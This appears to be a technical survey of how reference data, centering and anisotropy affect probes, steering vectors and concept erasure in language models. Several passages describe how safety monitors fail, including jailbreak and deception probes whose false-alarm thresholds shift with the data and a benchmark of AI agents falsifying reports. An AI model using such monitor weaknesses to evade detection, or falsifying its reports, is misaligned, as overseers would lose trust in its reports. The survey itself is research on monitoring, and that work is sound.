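# How the choice of reference data shapes the directions that safety methods find and edit inside language models

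## Reference data and the directions found inside a model

In research on the internals of language models, reference data is the text that researchers compare with examples of a concept to find that concept inside a model. To find deception, for example, a researcher collects passages in which a model deceives and reference passages in which it does not, runs the model on both, and looks for differences in the numbers the model computes. Researchers usually name the result after the concept ("the deception direction"), but it depends as much on the reference passages as on the deceptive ones.

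Several safety methods rest on comparisons of this kind, and some are in commercial use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes small detectors that use the model's internal numbers to identify requests for help with cyberattacks. Its findings informed the detectors Google has since deployed in Gemini. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic computed vectors for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used some of them to change the model's choices.

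### Activations and the linear assumption

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Most of the methods discussed here take their activations from the residual stream, the vector that connects the layers of a transformer (the standard design for language models). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines the residual stream as the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer takes its input from this sum and adds its output to it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

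Because everything goes into one sum, a single activation mixes the text's topic, format and grammar with whatever else the earlier layers have computed. Looking at the entries one at a time is not an obvious way to separate these. A list of a thousand numbers is also a point in a space of a thousand dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space and adjust the layers to match without changing the model's behaviour, so the architecture gives no single entry a special status. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are arrows in that space that usually involve many entries at once.

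The working assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, is that a concept such as anger corresponds to such an arrow, and that an activation's distance along it measures how strongly the concept is present. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong form, that models represent all their features this way, from a weak form, that they represent some of them this way. The strong form has counterexamples. For instance, some models place the days of the week on a circle, which needs two dimensions. The weak form is hard to refute because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the features it covers.

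Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is well defined only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data. In one of their examples, linear classifiers reading a model trained on the board game Othello could tell white pieces from black ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but accuracy rose to 99% when the feature was whether a piece was "mine" or "yours". The need to specify the data bears most on reference data, because a direction comes from a particular comparison between particular texts.

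### Probes, steering vectors and erasure

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a concept. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each entry of the activation by a learned weight and adds the results. If the total passes a threshold, the system flags the text. Probes are attractive because they add little to the cost of running the model, which computes its activations anyway. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes are more than 10,000 times cheaper than using a second language model to make the same judgement.

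To change a model's behavior with a steering vector, a researcher adds a fixed vector v to the activation h at some layer while the model generates text, so that later layers work from h + v. To test how steering affects preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues had their model choose between pairs of activities and converted the choices into Elo scores (the rating system used in chess). They then added an emotion vector while the model processed some of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303.

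Concept erasure takes something away. The aim is to change activations so that a linear classifier can no longer predict the concept from them. A basic edit of this type, which Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) give in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, subtracts the part of the activation that lies along v:

h′ = h − (h·v / |v|²) v

Afterwards nothing is left along v. Whether a classifier could still find the concept somewhere else is a separate matter.

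The three are different mathematical objects, although researchers often treat them as uses of one. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) discusses a well-known study of refusal in which Arditi and colleagues computed one vector, added it to activations in one experiment and projected it out of them in another. The vector's length affects the result of addition but not of projection, which depends only on the line the vector lies on. Probe weights differ even more, because they change in the opposite way when the units change. If someone measures one entry of the activation in units half as large, the number for a displacement along that entry doubles, but the probe weight must halve to give the same score. Equating a displacement with a vector of probe weights therefore requires choosing how to compare distances along different entries, and that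 choice often uses reference data too.

### Difference in means

A very common recipe for finding a direction is the difference in means. The researcher averages the activations on examples with the concept, averages those on examples without it, and subtracts:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

There is a good argument for using the mean difference between paired activations. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, consider contrastive pairs, meaning pairs of inputs, one positive and one negative, that should differ only in the concept. They look for the single vector that, added to every negative activation, lands closest to its positive partner. The mean of the differences gives the smallest average squared error, because the average of a set of points has the least total squared distance to them. In their tests on seven behaviours in a small Llama chat model, it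 also gave higher accuracy than the three alternatives they tried. On refusal, for example, it reached 90%, against 80% for a vector taken from a trained classifier.

But the theorem assumes a fixed set of pairs. If the researcher uses different negative examples, the best vector changes, and the proof gives no reason to prefer one set over another.

The subtraction removes anything the two sets share. Yao and colleagues note that adding a constant to every activation therefore has no effect on the difference. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a common workaround for cases where researchers lack a proper set of negatives, which is to subtract the average of the whole dataset, positives included. If a share p of the dataset has the concept, the result is (1 − p)(μ₊ − μ₋), where μ₊ is the average of the examples with the concept and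 μ₋ is the average of all the others. This vector is shorter than μ₊ − μ₋ but points in the same direction, so the direction still depends on which other examples the researcher happened to collect.

### The four jobs of reference data

Some methods use reference data to compute an average, which they subtract from the activations for a concept. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the vector for a word is the activation on the prompt "Tell me about" that word, minus the average over 100 unrelated nouns. Most nouns have no opposite to subtract, so the method uses a general average instead. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) had already recommended this step, known as centering, for steering towards concepts with no obvious counterpart. The choice of average affects what the vector means. Sofroniew and colleagues had their model write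 stories about characters feeling each emotion, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the mean across emotions. This removes whatever all the emotional stories have in common. Their "angry" vector therefore represents how angry stories differ from other emotional stories, which is not quite the same as how they differ from unemotional text.

Reference data can also supply a covariance, a table of how much activations vary along each direction and which directions vary together. Some methods use this covariance to rescale the space, so that a difference counts for less along directions where activations on ordinary text already vary a lot. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), for example, a direction gets less weight if the comparison classes spread out along it or are far from the common average.

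The choice of negative examples also shapes the direction. A plain difference in means uses only their average, which it subtracts, but a trained probe's weights depend on the individual examples. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the choice with film reviews. Comparing "This film is wonderful" with "This film is awful" sets praise against blame, while comparing it with "This film lasts two hours" sets an opinion against the lack of one. A researcher might label either result "positive sentiment". Negatives can also differ from positives in unintended ways. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, answer format and task framing among the common differences, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) adds that a direction estimated from limited data may absorb other factors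 that occur with the concept. The usual remedy is to use matched negatives, which share the topic or format of the positives.

The last use of reference data comes after the direction is fixed, when someone has to decide which probe scores count as alarms. They normally run the probe on ordinary inputs and choose a threshold that few of the scores exceed. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) keep this step separate from fitting the detector. They trained a linear probe on Llama-2 to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They set its threshold so that 5% of benign prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, would trigger it. With the same direction and threshold, the probe raised false alarms on 19.8% of benign prompts from real users.

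*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, shows how much a threshold can matter. One of its probes detects falsified reports with an AUROC of 0.979, meaning that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one almost 98% of the time. With the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate on neutral turns of conversation, the probe caught 18.9% of the falsified cases. At 2% it caught 56.8%, and at 5% it caught all of them. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 37 such cases, but they suggest that a modest change in the neutral conversations used to set the threshold could turn a useful detector into a poor one.

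### An example in three coordinates

To illustrate the effect on the direction, suppose an activation has three entries. The first is a large offset that all text of a given format shares, and real activations have something like it. The second measures how much the text is about finance (the topic), and the third measures how deceptive it is (the concept). The deceptive examples all happen to concern money, and their average activation is (100, 3, 2). The pure concept axis is (0, 0, 1).

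The table gives the cosine of the angle between that axis and the direction that results from each of four references. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

| Reference | Its average | Resulting direction | Cosine with the concept axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | (100, 3, 2) | 0.02 |
| General corpus | (100, 0, 0) | (0, 3, 2) | 0.55 |
| Topic-matched set | (100, 3, 0) | (0, 0, 2) | 1.00 |
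| Corpus in another format | (90, 0, 0) | (10, 3, 2) | 0.19 |

Without a reference, the direction is about 89 degrees from the concept's direction. It consists almost entirely of the offset, and its cosine similarity with the average of ordinary text, (100, 0, 0), is above 0.999. A vector built the same way for cookery would be nearly identical to it.

Subtracting a general corpus removes the offset but leaves the topic, so the direction behind the 0.55 contains more finance than deception. As a probe, it scores an honest text about finance, (100, 3, 0), at 9 and a deceptive text about something else, (100, 0, 2), at 4, so the honest text looks more deceptive. As a steering vector, it adds three units of finance for every two of deception. Projecting it out of the deceptive text leaves 69% of that text's deception coordinate.

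The topic-matched set gets a perfect 1.0 because deception is, by construction, the only remaining difference. A real dataset has thousands of dimensions, and a researcher can match only the properties that somebody thought of.

The 0.19 is perhaps the least expected of the four. Like the general corpus, this reference contains no finance and no deception, and it might be a sensible collection of web pages. But the deceptive examples are, say, chat transcripts, and the offset for chat differs by 10 from the offset for web pages. The subtraction cancels only what the two sets share, so this difference remains and outweighs the rest. Going from a web page to a chat then raises the resulting probe's score by 100, while deception raises it by 4.

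### Without a known axis

The example is artificial in that the pure concept axis is known. In a real model, nobody has that axis to compare against, but researchers can vary the reference data and see how the direction they find changes.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues varied the reference for sentences expressing symptoms of depression, using descriptions of flourishing, descriptions of ordinary functioning, or explicit statements that the symptom was absent. For each reference, they fitted a difference in means on some groups of symptoms and measured what share of the squared length of the corresponding difference in the remaining groups lay along the same line. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the share was 23% with flourishing as the reference, 35% with ordinary functioning and 80% with explicit absence. The uncertainty is large (the interval for the 23% figure runs from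 8% to 55%). In OLMo 3 7B, changing the reference from flourishing to explicit absence raised the share only from 21% to 29%.

The 80% score does not seem enough to conclude that explicit absence is the best reference, even for Llama. Each reference was scored against its own held-out contrast, so the score shows only that the direction recurs from one symptom to the next. It could recur for reasons other than depression. Sentences that deny a symptom may well share phrasing, such as negation, which would carry over to new symptoms as reliably as depression does.

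Some disagreement between directions is noise. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) splits one dataset by topic into halves and fits a direction on each. For English text in one of its models, agreement between the two directions was 0.86 when they were differences in means and 0.52 when they came from probe weights. For Yoruba, agreement between the differences in means was only 0.11. More data should reduce this kind of disagreement, but it would not change the gap between 0.55 and 0.19 in the three-coordinate example, where every average is exact and the references differ. When two references give different directions, it is unclear in what sense either one is the concept's direction.

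## Anisotropy and rogue dimensions

In the three-coordinate example, every activation of a given format shared a large offset in its first coordinate that outweighed both the topic and the concept. Some real models have offsets at least as lopsided. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found that one coordinate in the last layer of the language model XLNet averages 180, while the other 767 average about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. Coordinates like this distort the averages, covariances and similarity scores that researchers use to derive directions.

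### Measuring anisotropy

Activations are anisotropic if they tend to point in similar directions. The standard measure, which Kawin Ethayarajh proposed in 2019, is the expected cosine similarity between the activations of two randomly chosen tokens. Researchers estimate it by running the model on a corpus and averaging the cosines of many random pairs. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, unrelated vectors with no common offset have cosines close to 0. An average close to 1 means that the activations of almost any two tokens point in nearly the same direction.

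The cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate:

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (|u| |v|)

The term for coordinate i is that coordinate's contribution to the similarity of u and v. Averaging the term over random pairs gives the coordinate's contribution to anisotropy, and these contributions sum to the total anisotropy.

The vectors u = (100, 3, 2) and v = (100, −3, −2) have the same first coordinate and opposite values in the other two. Their cosine is 0.997, to which the three coordinates contribute 0.9987, −0.0009 and −0.0004. Subtracting their average, (100, 0, 0), leaves (0, 3, 2) and (0, −3, −2), whose cosine is −1. Subtracting (90, 0, 0) instead, the average of the corpus in another format, would give a cosine of 0.77.

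If two tokens are drawn independently, the expected cosine similarity between their activations equals the squared length of the average unit vector, which is the mean of all activations after each is scaled to length one. The expected cosine therefore depends only on this mean, so a coordinate that varies symmetrically around zero contributes nothing to it, however large the variation.

### Rogue dimensions in four older models

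Timkey and van Schijndel studied versions of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet with 12 layers and 768 coordinates. They took 85,000 tokens from random English Wikipedia articles and measured how much each coordinate contributed to the average cosine similarity of 500,000 random pairs. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for more than 99% of the average similarity. In the last layer of GPT-2, three coordinates together accounted for 97%. They called these dominant coordinates rogue dimensions. In Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word one fixed vector, the average cosine similarity was only about 0.1, and no coordinate accounted for much more than a tenth of it.

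A large constant offset would be fairly harmless on its own, because it would push every cosine towards 1 but leave the other coordinates to determine which pairs were more similar. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore also removed the top coordinate, recomputed the cosines and correlated them with the originals. In XLNet's last layer, r² was 0.028, so the cosines from the other 767 coordinates explained less than 3% of the variation in the original ones. In layer 11 of BERT, r² was 0.046. In GPT-2's last layer, it was 0.82 after they removed one coordinate and 0.23 after they removed three.

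To test how much these prominent coordinates affect the model's predictions, the two researchers set one coordinate at a time to zero in one of the last four layers and measured how far the predicted word probabilities moved. In GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominate similarity barely changed the predictions. The mismatch was milder in BERT, where rogue dimensions often had more influence than other coordinates, though not in proportion to their share of the cosine. Rogue dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in a text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, two tokens in first position had an average cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere.

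Their repair was standardization. For each coordinate, the researcher subtracts the mean μ over a corpus and divides by the standard deviation σ:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Timkey and van Schijndel checked the result against human ratings of how similar 4,577 pairs of words are. Standardization brought the cosines closer to the ratings in all but the early layers of BERT. Late layers, which earlier studies had found to represent word meaning poorly, now did about as well as the middle ones or better. What had looked like a fact about late layers was largely an effect of using cosine on them. (Standardization is a limited form of whitening: it equalizes the variance of each coordinate but leaves correlations between coordinates alone.)

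Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation helped in most cases, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates vary so much that they still dominate the cosine similarity after centering.

### Shifted means, high variance and massive activations

Researchers use "anisotropy" for several properties that need different remedies. The simplest is a shifted mean, where all activations share an offset. Centering, which subtracts the average activation, removes this offset completely if the average comes from suitable data. Biś and colleagues found that centering made several language models almost perfectly isotropic.

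High variance in a few coordinates can also distort cosine similarity, and centering doesn't fix it. Suppose the first coordinate is 50 for half of all tokens and −50 for the other half, while the second (topic) is ±3 and the third (concept) is ±2. The mean and the expected cosine are then both zero. But the cosine of (50, 3, 2) and (−50, 3, 2) is −0.99, even though they agree on topic and concept, and the cosine of (50, 3, 2) and (50, −3, −2) is 0.99, even though they disagree on both. Standardization changes these cosines to 0.33 and −0.33, which is the right order if the goal is to compare topic and concept.

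This second property seems to be the better predictor of when cosine fails. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 similarity measures on 19 models that turn sentences into vectors. On some models, measures based on ranks or absolute differences agreed with human labels better than cosine did. Their advantage had a linear correlation of 0.95 with the share of variance in the single most variable coordinate, but only 0.69 with the average cosine of random pairs. The first correlation drops to 0.91 without GPT-2, an extreme case with 41% of its variance in one coordinate. The gap between the two predictors is also narrower when measured by rank correlation, so the study is good evidence for measuring variance, though less so for any one formula.

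*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes massive activations as extreme values in a few coordinates of a few particular tokens, often several orders of magnitude above the usual scale. The values in these coordinates rise together and keep nearly fixed ratios.

These values are confined to the middle of the network because specific parts of the model add them and later cancel them. Each transformer layer has two blocks, one for attention and one (the feed-forward block) that processes each token separately. In Qwen3 8B, which has 72 blocks, block 14 adds the extreme values to the residual stream. They persist because the blocks that follow add far smaller amounts, until blocks 70 and 72 add values of the opposite sign and bring the activation back to its normal range. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the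 extreme values to a single coordinate in the input to the feed-forward block that adds them. A token develops massive activations once that coordinate passes a certain level. These tokens are usually the first in the text or others with little meaning.

According to Sun and colleagues, the model uses these tokens like extra stored parameters. It normalizes each activation before passing it to the next block, and when a few values are much larger than the rest, the normalized result is almost the same whatever the text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise finds that these activations keep a stable direction after they form, which makes the representations less diverse.

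Massive activations can cause centering to increase anisotropy among ordinary tokens instead of reducing it. Suppose that a corpus consists of 100-token texts and that activations have 1,000 coordinates, all varying around zero with a standard deviation of 1, except that the first token of every text has the value 10,000 in one coordinate. Two ordinary tokens have an average cosine of about 0. The corpus mean in the affected coordinate is 100, so after centering every ordinary token has roughly −100 there, and their average cosine rises to about 0.91. Standardization would undo this, since the coordinate's standard deviation is about 995, but it would also shrink any variation among ordinary tokens in that coordinate by the same factor. Leaving first tokens out of the average avoids both problems.

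### Whether transformers have to be anisotropic

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, argue that rare tokens cannot be the whole cause of anisotropy. According to an early explanation, text contains many rare tokens, and the training objective keeps pushing their vectors in the same direction. Godey and colleagues measured random cosines in language models that read characters or bytes and so have few or no rare tokens, and all were clearly anisotropic in at least one layer. Two of the four transformers trained on images were also clearly anisotropic in at least one layer, and those trained on speech had an average cosine of at least 0.2 in every layer. Most of the convolutional image models they tested, which use an older design, were close to isotropic.

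Their proposed mechanism involves attention, the operation by which a token draws on other tokens. The model computes a "query" vector and a "key" vector for each token, and the dot product of a query and a key determines how much one token attends to another. The model needs large dot products to focus sharply on a few tokens, and a common offset in the queries and keys is one way to get them. In saved checkpoints from the training of a BERT model, the average query and the average key came to point in the same direction in some layers and in opposite directions in others, while attention became sharper. Godey and colleagues also added an artificial offset to the inputs of an untrained transformer block, and its attention sharpened too. They acknowledge that offsets may help attention to sharpen, or that pressure for sharp attention may produce the offsets.

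*Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* (Machina and Mercer, 2024) presents the large Pythia models as a counterexample. These transformers were trained on ordinary text, yet their embeddings are isotropic. Machina and Mercer trace this to how training tunes the final normalization step.

A single isotropic family refutes the claim that the architecture forces anisotropy. The other two image transformers that Godey and colleagues tested had low cosines in every layer. Attention does not seem to be necessary for anisotropy either. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) measured an average cosine of 0.9999 between sentences in the internal state of Mamba-130M, which uses a recurrent state instead of attention. Most of the evidence fits the weaker claim that attention makes anisotropy likely.

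The Pythia result offers limited reassurance for probing or steering a model. Probes and steering vectors often work on the middle layers, and isotropy after the final normalization, which follows all the layers, does not guarantee isotropy in the middle ones.

### Whether anisotropy does harm

Anisotropy appears to do clear harm in Wagh and Singh's Mamba study. They trained a small classifier on the raw internal states to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. It labeled all 1,043 test sentences grammatical, including the 322 that were not. They conclude that the states are so similar that the classifier in effect receives a constant input.

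This explanation seems incomplete. The same raw states supported 79% accuracy on a sentiment task, so they carry usable information. In the same study, RoBERTa's sentence vectors had an average cosine of 0.9985, yet a classifier trained on them learned something about grammar. The classifier's normalization step rescales each vector using only that vector's entries, which does not remove an offset common to all sentences. Standardizing across sentences might have made the training work. The result shows that anisotropy can make a particular training setup fail, but not that the information is missing.

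Some papers also argue that anisotropy is useful, or at least not worth removing. *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (2024) argues that activations cannot both be perfectly isotropic and form clusters, and classification works best when the classes form clusters. However, the argument concerns ideal solutions and, according to the paper's limitations section, does not show how trained models behave on new data. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (Rudman and Eickhoff, 2023) found that making a model less isotropic during fine-tuning can improve its performance.

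In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) suggest why training might favor anisotropy. They derived a small set of directions from a model's activations during training and found that the gradients, which determine how training changes the model, were stronger along these directions than along an equal number of control directions. If training keeps reinforcing a few directions, anisotropy may be a by-product of the model compressing what it learns, and this compression may help it generalize. The measurements support the first part of this explanation, but the benefit for generalization remains a suggestion.

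Much of the disagreement goes away if we separate harm to the model from harm to the researcher's measurements. A model can work well even if cosine similarity is useless for comparing its activations.

### Anisotropy in 21 multilingual models

The best evidence for this separation comes from *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026). They applied four published measures of how far a model represents different languages in the same way to 21 models from five families, with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. The measurements used 1,012 sentences translated into ten languages. As an outside check, they fine-tuned each model on English data for five tasks and tested it in the other languages. A model's transfer score is its average result on these tests.

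As diagnostics, they also recorded the average random cosine and the number of principal components needed to retain 98% of the variance, both at the layer where sharing peaks. The cosine ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. Principal components are perpendicular directions chosen in order of how much the data varies along them, after subtracting the mean. The procedure always kept at least two components. The table gives their results for six of the models.

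| Model | Average random cosine | Components for 98% of variance | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 of 4,096 | 0.41 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.86 | 20 of 1,024 | 0.44 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 of 2,048 | 0.55 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 of 4,096 | 0.60 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 of 2,048 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 of 4,096 | 0.67 |

The usual measure of anisotropy, average cosine, does not distinguish OPT-6.7B from Qwen3-8B. Both models have the same average cosine and a shifted mean, but OPT spreads its variance over thousands of directions, while Qwen3 has almost all of its variance in two or fewer.

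The concentration of variance made one of the four sharing measures unreliable. That measure first reduces the activations to the components that hold 98% of the variance, then fits a cluster to each language and counts how many tokens fit another language's cluster better than their own. It gave 0.90 for Qwen3-8B, which suggests that the languages are thoroughly mixed. Holmström and colleagues then trained probes to identify the language of a text. In models with concentrated variance, the probes' accuracy was at chance, about 10%, on the two retained components, but 96–99% on the discarded directions. The reduction had therefore removed the information that distinguishes the languages. XGLM-4.5B, whose variance is not concentrated, scored 0.03 on the measure and BLOOM-7.1B scored 0.79, although XGLM-4.5B's transfer score is not far below BLOOM-7.1B's.

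Massive activations could produce this pattern. If a few tokens have enormous values, most of the variance lies between those tokens and all the others, and ordinary tokens from every language fall close together in the two-component plane. Dropping the affected tokens and repeating the analysis would test this directly.

The measure that best predicted transfer is computed in the full space. It counts how often a token's five nearest neighbors include tokens from other languages, and its rank correlation with the transfer score was 0.90. Centering the activations first changed its peak value by at most 0.010 in any model. Centering changed the peak by up to 0.127 in a version that averages each sentence into a single vector before finding neighbors.

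A third measure, CKA, compares the overall pattern of similarities between sentences in two languages. It had almost no relation to transfer (0.14). Holmström and colleagues say that the common direction of the activations inflates CKA. But the formula they used first subtracts the mean of every coordinate, so a common offset cannot inflate it. A few high-variance directions are a more likely cause.

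None of this indicates that anisotropy hurts the models themselves. Holmström and colleagues point out that Qwen3 and SmolLM3 transferred best of the five families, although their random cosines reach 0.99 and two components hold nearly all of their variance. These results don't show that anisotropy helps either, because OPT-6.7B also has a cosine of 0.99 but has one of the weakest scores, and the families differ in training data as well as geometry. OPT, for example, learned mostly from English text.

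### Large coordinates as controls

Timkey and van Schijndel found that removing rogue dimensions in the late layers of GPT-2 and XLNet had little effect on the running model, as would be expected if these dimensions were only noise. Roh, Cho and Kim (2026), in *Embracing Anisotropy*, found much larger effects in newer models. They set one coordinate at a time to zero in every layer and tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Removing the most important coordinate for each subject lowered the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 73% to 22%, slightly below what guessing among four answers would give. In a small Gemma 2 model, accuracy fell from 57% to 42%. Removing most other coordinates had little effect.

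The two studies are compatible. Timkey and van Schijndel changed a single late layer in small models, while Roh and colleagues changed all layers, including those where massive activations affect the computation. Zeroing a coordinate also removes its mean, and if later layers depend on a near-constant value there, the model breaks whether or not the coordinate carries information about the text. That would fit Sun and colleagues' view that massive activations act as extra parameters. They also report that a change of architecture can suppress massive activations without making the model worse at language modeling, so a model does not need to develop them, though one that has them may depend on them.

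Roh and colleagues argue that large coordinates carry meaning. They ranked the coordinates of the Gemma model by average size and looked at which tokens activated the top ones. On a biology question, one coordinate was highest on words such as "ATP" and "respiration". Another had a value of 2,048 on the start-of-text marker, 324 on the first word, and 130 to 147 on topic words such as "biology" and "cellular". This second coordinate thus held both a massive activation and, at a much smaller scale, a usable signal about the topic.

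They then steered with these coordinates alone. For each subject, they took the difference in means between questions the model had answered correctly and questions it had answered incorrectly. They added this vector either in full or only in the largest coordinates. Using only the largest coordinates raised accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, compared with 1.5 for the full vector. It did better than the full vector in 34 of the 57 subjects, worse in 5 and the same in 18.

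The advantage is probably somewhat overstated. Each subject had only 50 test questions, so one question is worth two percentage points, and Roh and colleagues report the best accuracy each method reached over all settings. The restricted version has an additional setting, the number of coordinates, which gives it more chances to score well by luck. Even so, if the largest coordinates were noise, a vector restricted to them should not work, let alone match the full vector.

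This evidence is a reason not to delete large coordinates from a running model on the assumption that they are useless. It does not apply to standardizing a copy of the activations to measure similarity, because that leaves the model's own activations unchanged.

### Computing a mean, a principal component or a cosine

A difference in means cancels a shared offset, but it cancels massive activations only if both sets contain the same proportion of affected tokens. Suppose, as before, that the first token of each text has the value 10,000 in one coordinate and that a researcher averages over all tokens. If the deceptive texts are 50 tokens long and the honest ones 100, the averages in that coordinate are 200 and 100. The resulting "deception direction" has a component of 100 that reflects only text length and is likely to outweigh everything else. The researcher can prevent this by excluding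 the affected tokens or by reading every text at a comparable position.

Principal components rank directions by variance, which is a poor guide to relevance in these models. Anyone who reduces activations to the top components should also train a probe on the discarded part, as Holmström and colleagues did. Some researchers recommend removing the top components to correct anisotropy, but this is not always safe either. When Parupudi removed the top ten from models with concentrated variance, the correlation between cosine similarity and human labels rose from 0.32 to 0.42, while removing ten random directions had little effect. On models with evenly spread variance, removing the top ten lowered the correlation by about 0.01, because those components carried real information.

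A cosine between two activations means little without the average cosine for random pairs from the same layer. If that average is 0.99, a cosine of 0.99 is no evidence of similarity. The share of variance in the largest coordinate is also worth computing, because random cosines alone would not distinguish OPT from Qwen3. When that share is high, a researcher can standardize the activations or use a rank-based measure.

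The same caution applies to a cosine between two concept directions, because a high-variance coordinate can survive the subtraction in both and make them look alike. Listing the largest terms uᵢvᵢ / (|u| |v|) is a quick way to check for this. If one coordinate out of several thousand supplies most of a cosine of 0.9, the two directions may have little in common beyond that coordinate.

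## Centering: which average to subtract

A difference in means cancels any offset that all text shares, so researchers don't need to know the offset. When they have only examples of the concept, they have to estimate the offset from other text. If each activation is the sum of the offset b and a part x that depends on the text, the average over the examples still contains b, which may be much larger than the rest. Centering therefore matters most for concepts with no natural opposite, such as a literary genre or the planet Jupiter.

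The average over any real sample of text is the offset b plus a contribution from what the sample contains. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues note that even texts chosen to represent the absence of a concept can have a nonzero mean. The choice of sample therefore determines what the researcher subtracts along with b.

Replacing the average r with another average r′ shifts every concept vector in a family by r − r′. The difference between two vectors, such as "angry" minus "calm", is therefore the same for any average. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) gives a formal version of this result, in which steering with the difference between two centered vectors is equivalent to ordinary difference-in-means steering. The family's principal components don't change either, because principal component analysis begins by subtracting the family's own mean. But the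 cosine between two vectors does change, and so does the effect of using one vector on its own.

### Mean-centered steering

An early steering method called ActAdd built a vector from two opposing prompts, for instance by subtracting the activation on "Hate" from the activation on "Love". This is not much help with fantasy stories, which have no opposite. In 2023 Ole Jorgensen and colleagues proposed a general substitute in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*. They write each activation from a target dataset as

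xᵢ = αᵢ f + b + vᵢ

Here f is the behavior that the dataset exhibits, αᵢ is how strongly text i exhibits it, b is the offset, and vᵢ is noise specific to text i. If the noise averages out over many texts, the mean approaches αf + b. The researcher then averages over a sample of the model's training data, treats the result as an estimate of b, and subtracts it.

The decomposition makes f look more like a pure concept than it is. Anything that all the target texts share ends up in f, so a vector from sports stories also contains whatever distinguishes stories from other text. The training sample also has its own average content, so the method estimates how the target dataset differs from typical training text, which may not be what the researcher wants.

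Still, centering can make a large difference. Jorgensen and colleagues took a vector for each of three genres from GPT-2 XL and listed the five vocabulary tokens that had the largest inner product with it. Without centering, fantasy, science fiction and sports all produced the same list: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After centering, the fantasy list included "enchanted" and "magical", the science fiction list "humankind" and "interstellar", and the sports list "victorious" and "cheering".

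They also tested function vectors, which are averages over prompts that demonstrate a task, such as naming a country's capital. Adding such a vector should make the model perform the task without examples. At layer 15 of GPT-J, centering raised average accuracy on six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7%. Most of the gain came from naming capitals and translating English into French, while the other four tasks improved only slightly. In a test on toxic comments, GPT-2 Small's continuations were less toxic with a centered vector from "loving" text than with the uncentered version or with "Love" minus "Hate".

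Centering helped at only some layers of GPT-J. Jorgensen and colleagues had expected it to help most where anisotropy was strongest, but differences in anisotropy between layers did not predict where it worked. This may be because the damage from an uncentered vector depends more on the steering strength, and on how later layers use b, than on the degree of anisotropy. Adding λ times such a vector to an activation b + x gives (1 + λ)b + x + λαf. If b dominates the length, the normalization before the next block shrinks both the original content x and the added concept by a factor of about 1 + λ. That factor is nearly the same whether random activations have an average cosine of 0.9 or 0.99.

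### What each average leaves in the vector

Researchers now subtract several kinds of average, and the resulting vectors can be quite different. Suppose an activation has four entries: the offset, story style, emotional intensity, and unpleasantness. The average over angry stories is (100, 5, 4, 3) and the average over happy stories is (100, 5, 4, −3). The table leaves out the offset wherever the subtraction has removed it.

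| Average subtracted | "Angry" | "Happy" | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (100, 5, 4, 3) | (100, 5, 4, −3) | 0.998 |
| General text: (100, 0, 0, 0) | (5, 4, 3) | (5, 4, −3) | 0.64 |
| Neutral stories: (100, 5, 0, 0) | (0, 4, 3) | (0, 4, −3) | 0.28 |
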